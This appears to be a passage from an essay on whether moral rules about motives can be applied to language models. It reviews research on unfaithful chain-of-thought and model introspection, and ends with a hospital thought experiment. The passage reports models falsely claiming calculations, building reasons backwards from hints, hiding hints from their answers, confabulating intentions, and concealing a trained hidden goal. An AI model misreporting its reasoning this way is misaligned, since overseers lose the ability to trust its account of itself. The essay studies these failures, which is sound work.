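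When Claude adds 36 and 59, one part of the computation estimates the size of the answer while another works out the last digit. Asked how it got 95, Claude describes the method children learn at school, carrying the 1, which is not how it added the numbers. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

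Claude showed something closer to a bad motive on harder problems. When researchers asked it for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. Their method captures only a fraction of what happens inside the model, even for short prompts, so they could have missed it. When they also hinted at an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint, writing steps that looked like reasons for the answer but had been chosen to lead to it. On an easier problem, finding the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the computation.

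Other experiments test a model's stated reasoning without looking inside the model. Researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the hint was that a Stanford professor favored an answer picked at random from those the model had not given. If the model switches to that answer, the hint has probably influenced it, and researchers can check whether its stated reasoning mentions the hint.

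Many current models write out a long passage of "thinking" before they answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) compares how often the thinking and the answer acknowledged a hint. In three models, the difference was extreme:

| Model | Thinking acknowledged the hint | Answer acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

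Readers would usually learn about the hint from the model's thinking, but almost never from its answers alone. The figures are rough because they come from a keyword search, and a model can mention a hint without being influenced by it. Two automated methods of judging whether the reasoning was faithful also disagreed, giving overall rates of 69.7 percent and 82.6 percent. So even with the full text, it is not obvious how often a model has stated what influenced it.

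*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced its answer. This is plausible, since a student who changes her answer after hearing the professor's opinion may then work through the problem properly and describe that work honestly, without mentioning the professor. But such an omission is a serious problem for a rule about motives, because the missing consideration may be the one the rule depends on.

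Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether models can detect their own internal states. He recorded the pattern of activity inside a model when a prompt was about a certain word, then added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He told the model that he might be injecting thoughts and asked whether it noticed one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported noticing one. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the injection.

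In another experiment, on intention, Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced it to reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say this, the model normally called it an accident. But if he had added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity while it was processing the sentence, it often said it had meant to say "bread" and made up an explanation. Adding the pattern after the forced reply did not have this effect.

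The model's answer depended partly on its state before the reply, which is some evidence that it can consult an earlier intention. But the experimenter had planted the evidence of that intention, and the model's explanation of it was false. The conditions were also artificial, and detecting a single planted word is much simpler than identifying the motive for a decision.

Newer models may do better, since Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models Lindsey tested and generally performed best. The way researchers ask also matters. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that when researchers simply asked a model whether they had injected a concept, it gave "yes" a probability of 0.3 percent if they had and 0.2 percent if they had not. The paper nevertheless argues that models can detect earlier injections, and warns that standard tests could miss such self-knowledge. A model's failure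 to report a state therefore does not prove that it lacks access to that state.

### Checking motives and checking plans

Suppose the hospital in Scanlon's cases asks a language model how to treat its patients. In Drug/Transplant, the model proposes to withhold medicine from the man in Room A so that surgeons can use his organs to save five others. A rule against using harm as a means forbids this. The staff, a second program, or the model itself can apply the rule by reading the plan and checking whether the five would still be saved if the man recovered.

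Lindsey does not count a model's report as introspective if the model could have inferred it from its own earlier output. A written plan is earlier output, so a model that checks its own plan is not introspecting in his sense, but doing something like checking somebody else's plan.

In Drug Shortage, by contrast, the model proposes to give the scarce medicine to the five patients who can share it. This plan does not depend on anyone's death. But suppose the nationality in the other man's notes tipped the choice. The choice would then violate a rule about motives but not a rule about plans. If the staff ask the model for its reason, its answer will probably be that five lives matter more than one. A person would say that, and the model may have learned to explain such decisions from what people write, so its answer may not reflect what actually produced this one.

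A rule about motives adds something to a rule about plans only in cases like this, where the plan is acceptable and the motive is not. In these cases inspecting the plan won't reveal the motive, so the rule depends on the model's report about itself or on a laborious examination of its internal activity. Anthropic says that tracing a computation takes a few hours of human effort even for a prompt of only tens of words, which is too slow for a hospital that has to treat six patients today.

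What the model should do when it is unsure of its motive also matters. If it must refuse whenever it detects a bad motive, it will still act on any bad motive it fails to detect. Requiring it to refuse unless it can confirm that its motive is good may leave all six patients untreated. Thomson made the same objection about the doctor who cannot work out her intentions while her patient is in agony. A human doctor may also be poor at identifying her motives, but there is usually little risk that someone else has planted one.

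The hospital could learn more by giving the model the same case with a different nationality in the notes. If the model then chose differently, the staff would have good evidence that nationality had influenced it. As in the tests by Ward and colleagues, this evidence would come from the model's choices, not its account of itself. Critics of double effect would also want the model corrected, because the same tendency could lead to patients' deaths in other cases.

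A rule about plans can also lead to errors, because a model may not write down the plan it is following. Claude chooses the last word of a rhyming couplet's second line before it writes that line. In one couplet the word was "rabbit", and when researchers suppressed the model's internal pattern for it, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Anthropic also studied a version of Claude that it had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The model tended not to reveal the goal when asked directly, but researchers found signs of it in the model's internal activity.

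The hospital can guard against this by having the staff carry out only the steps they have approved. The staff can also change the circumstances and see what the model proposes next. If its plan depends on the man in Room A dying, his unexpected recovery should lead it to propose something else, even if it never mentioned his organs.
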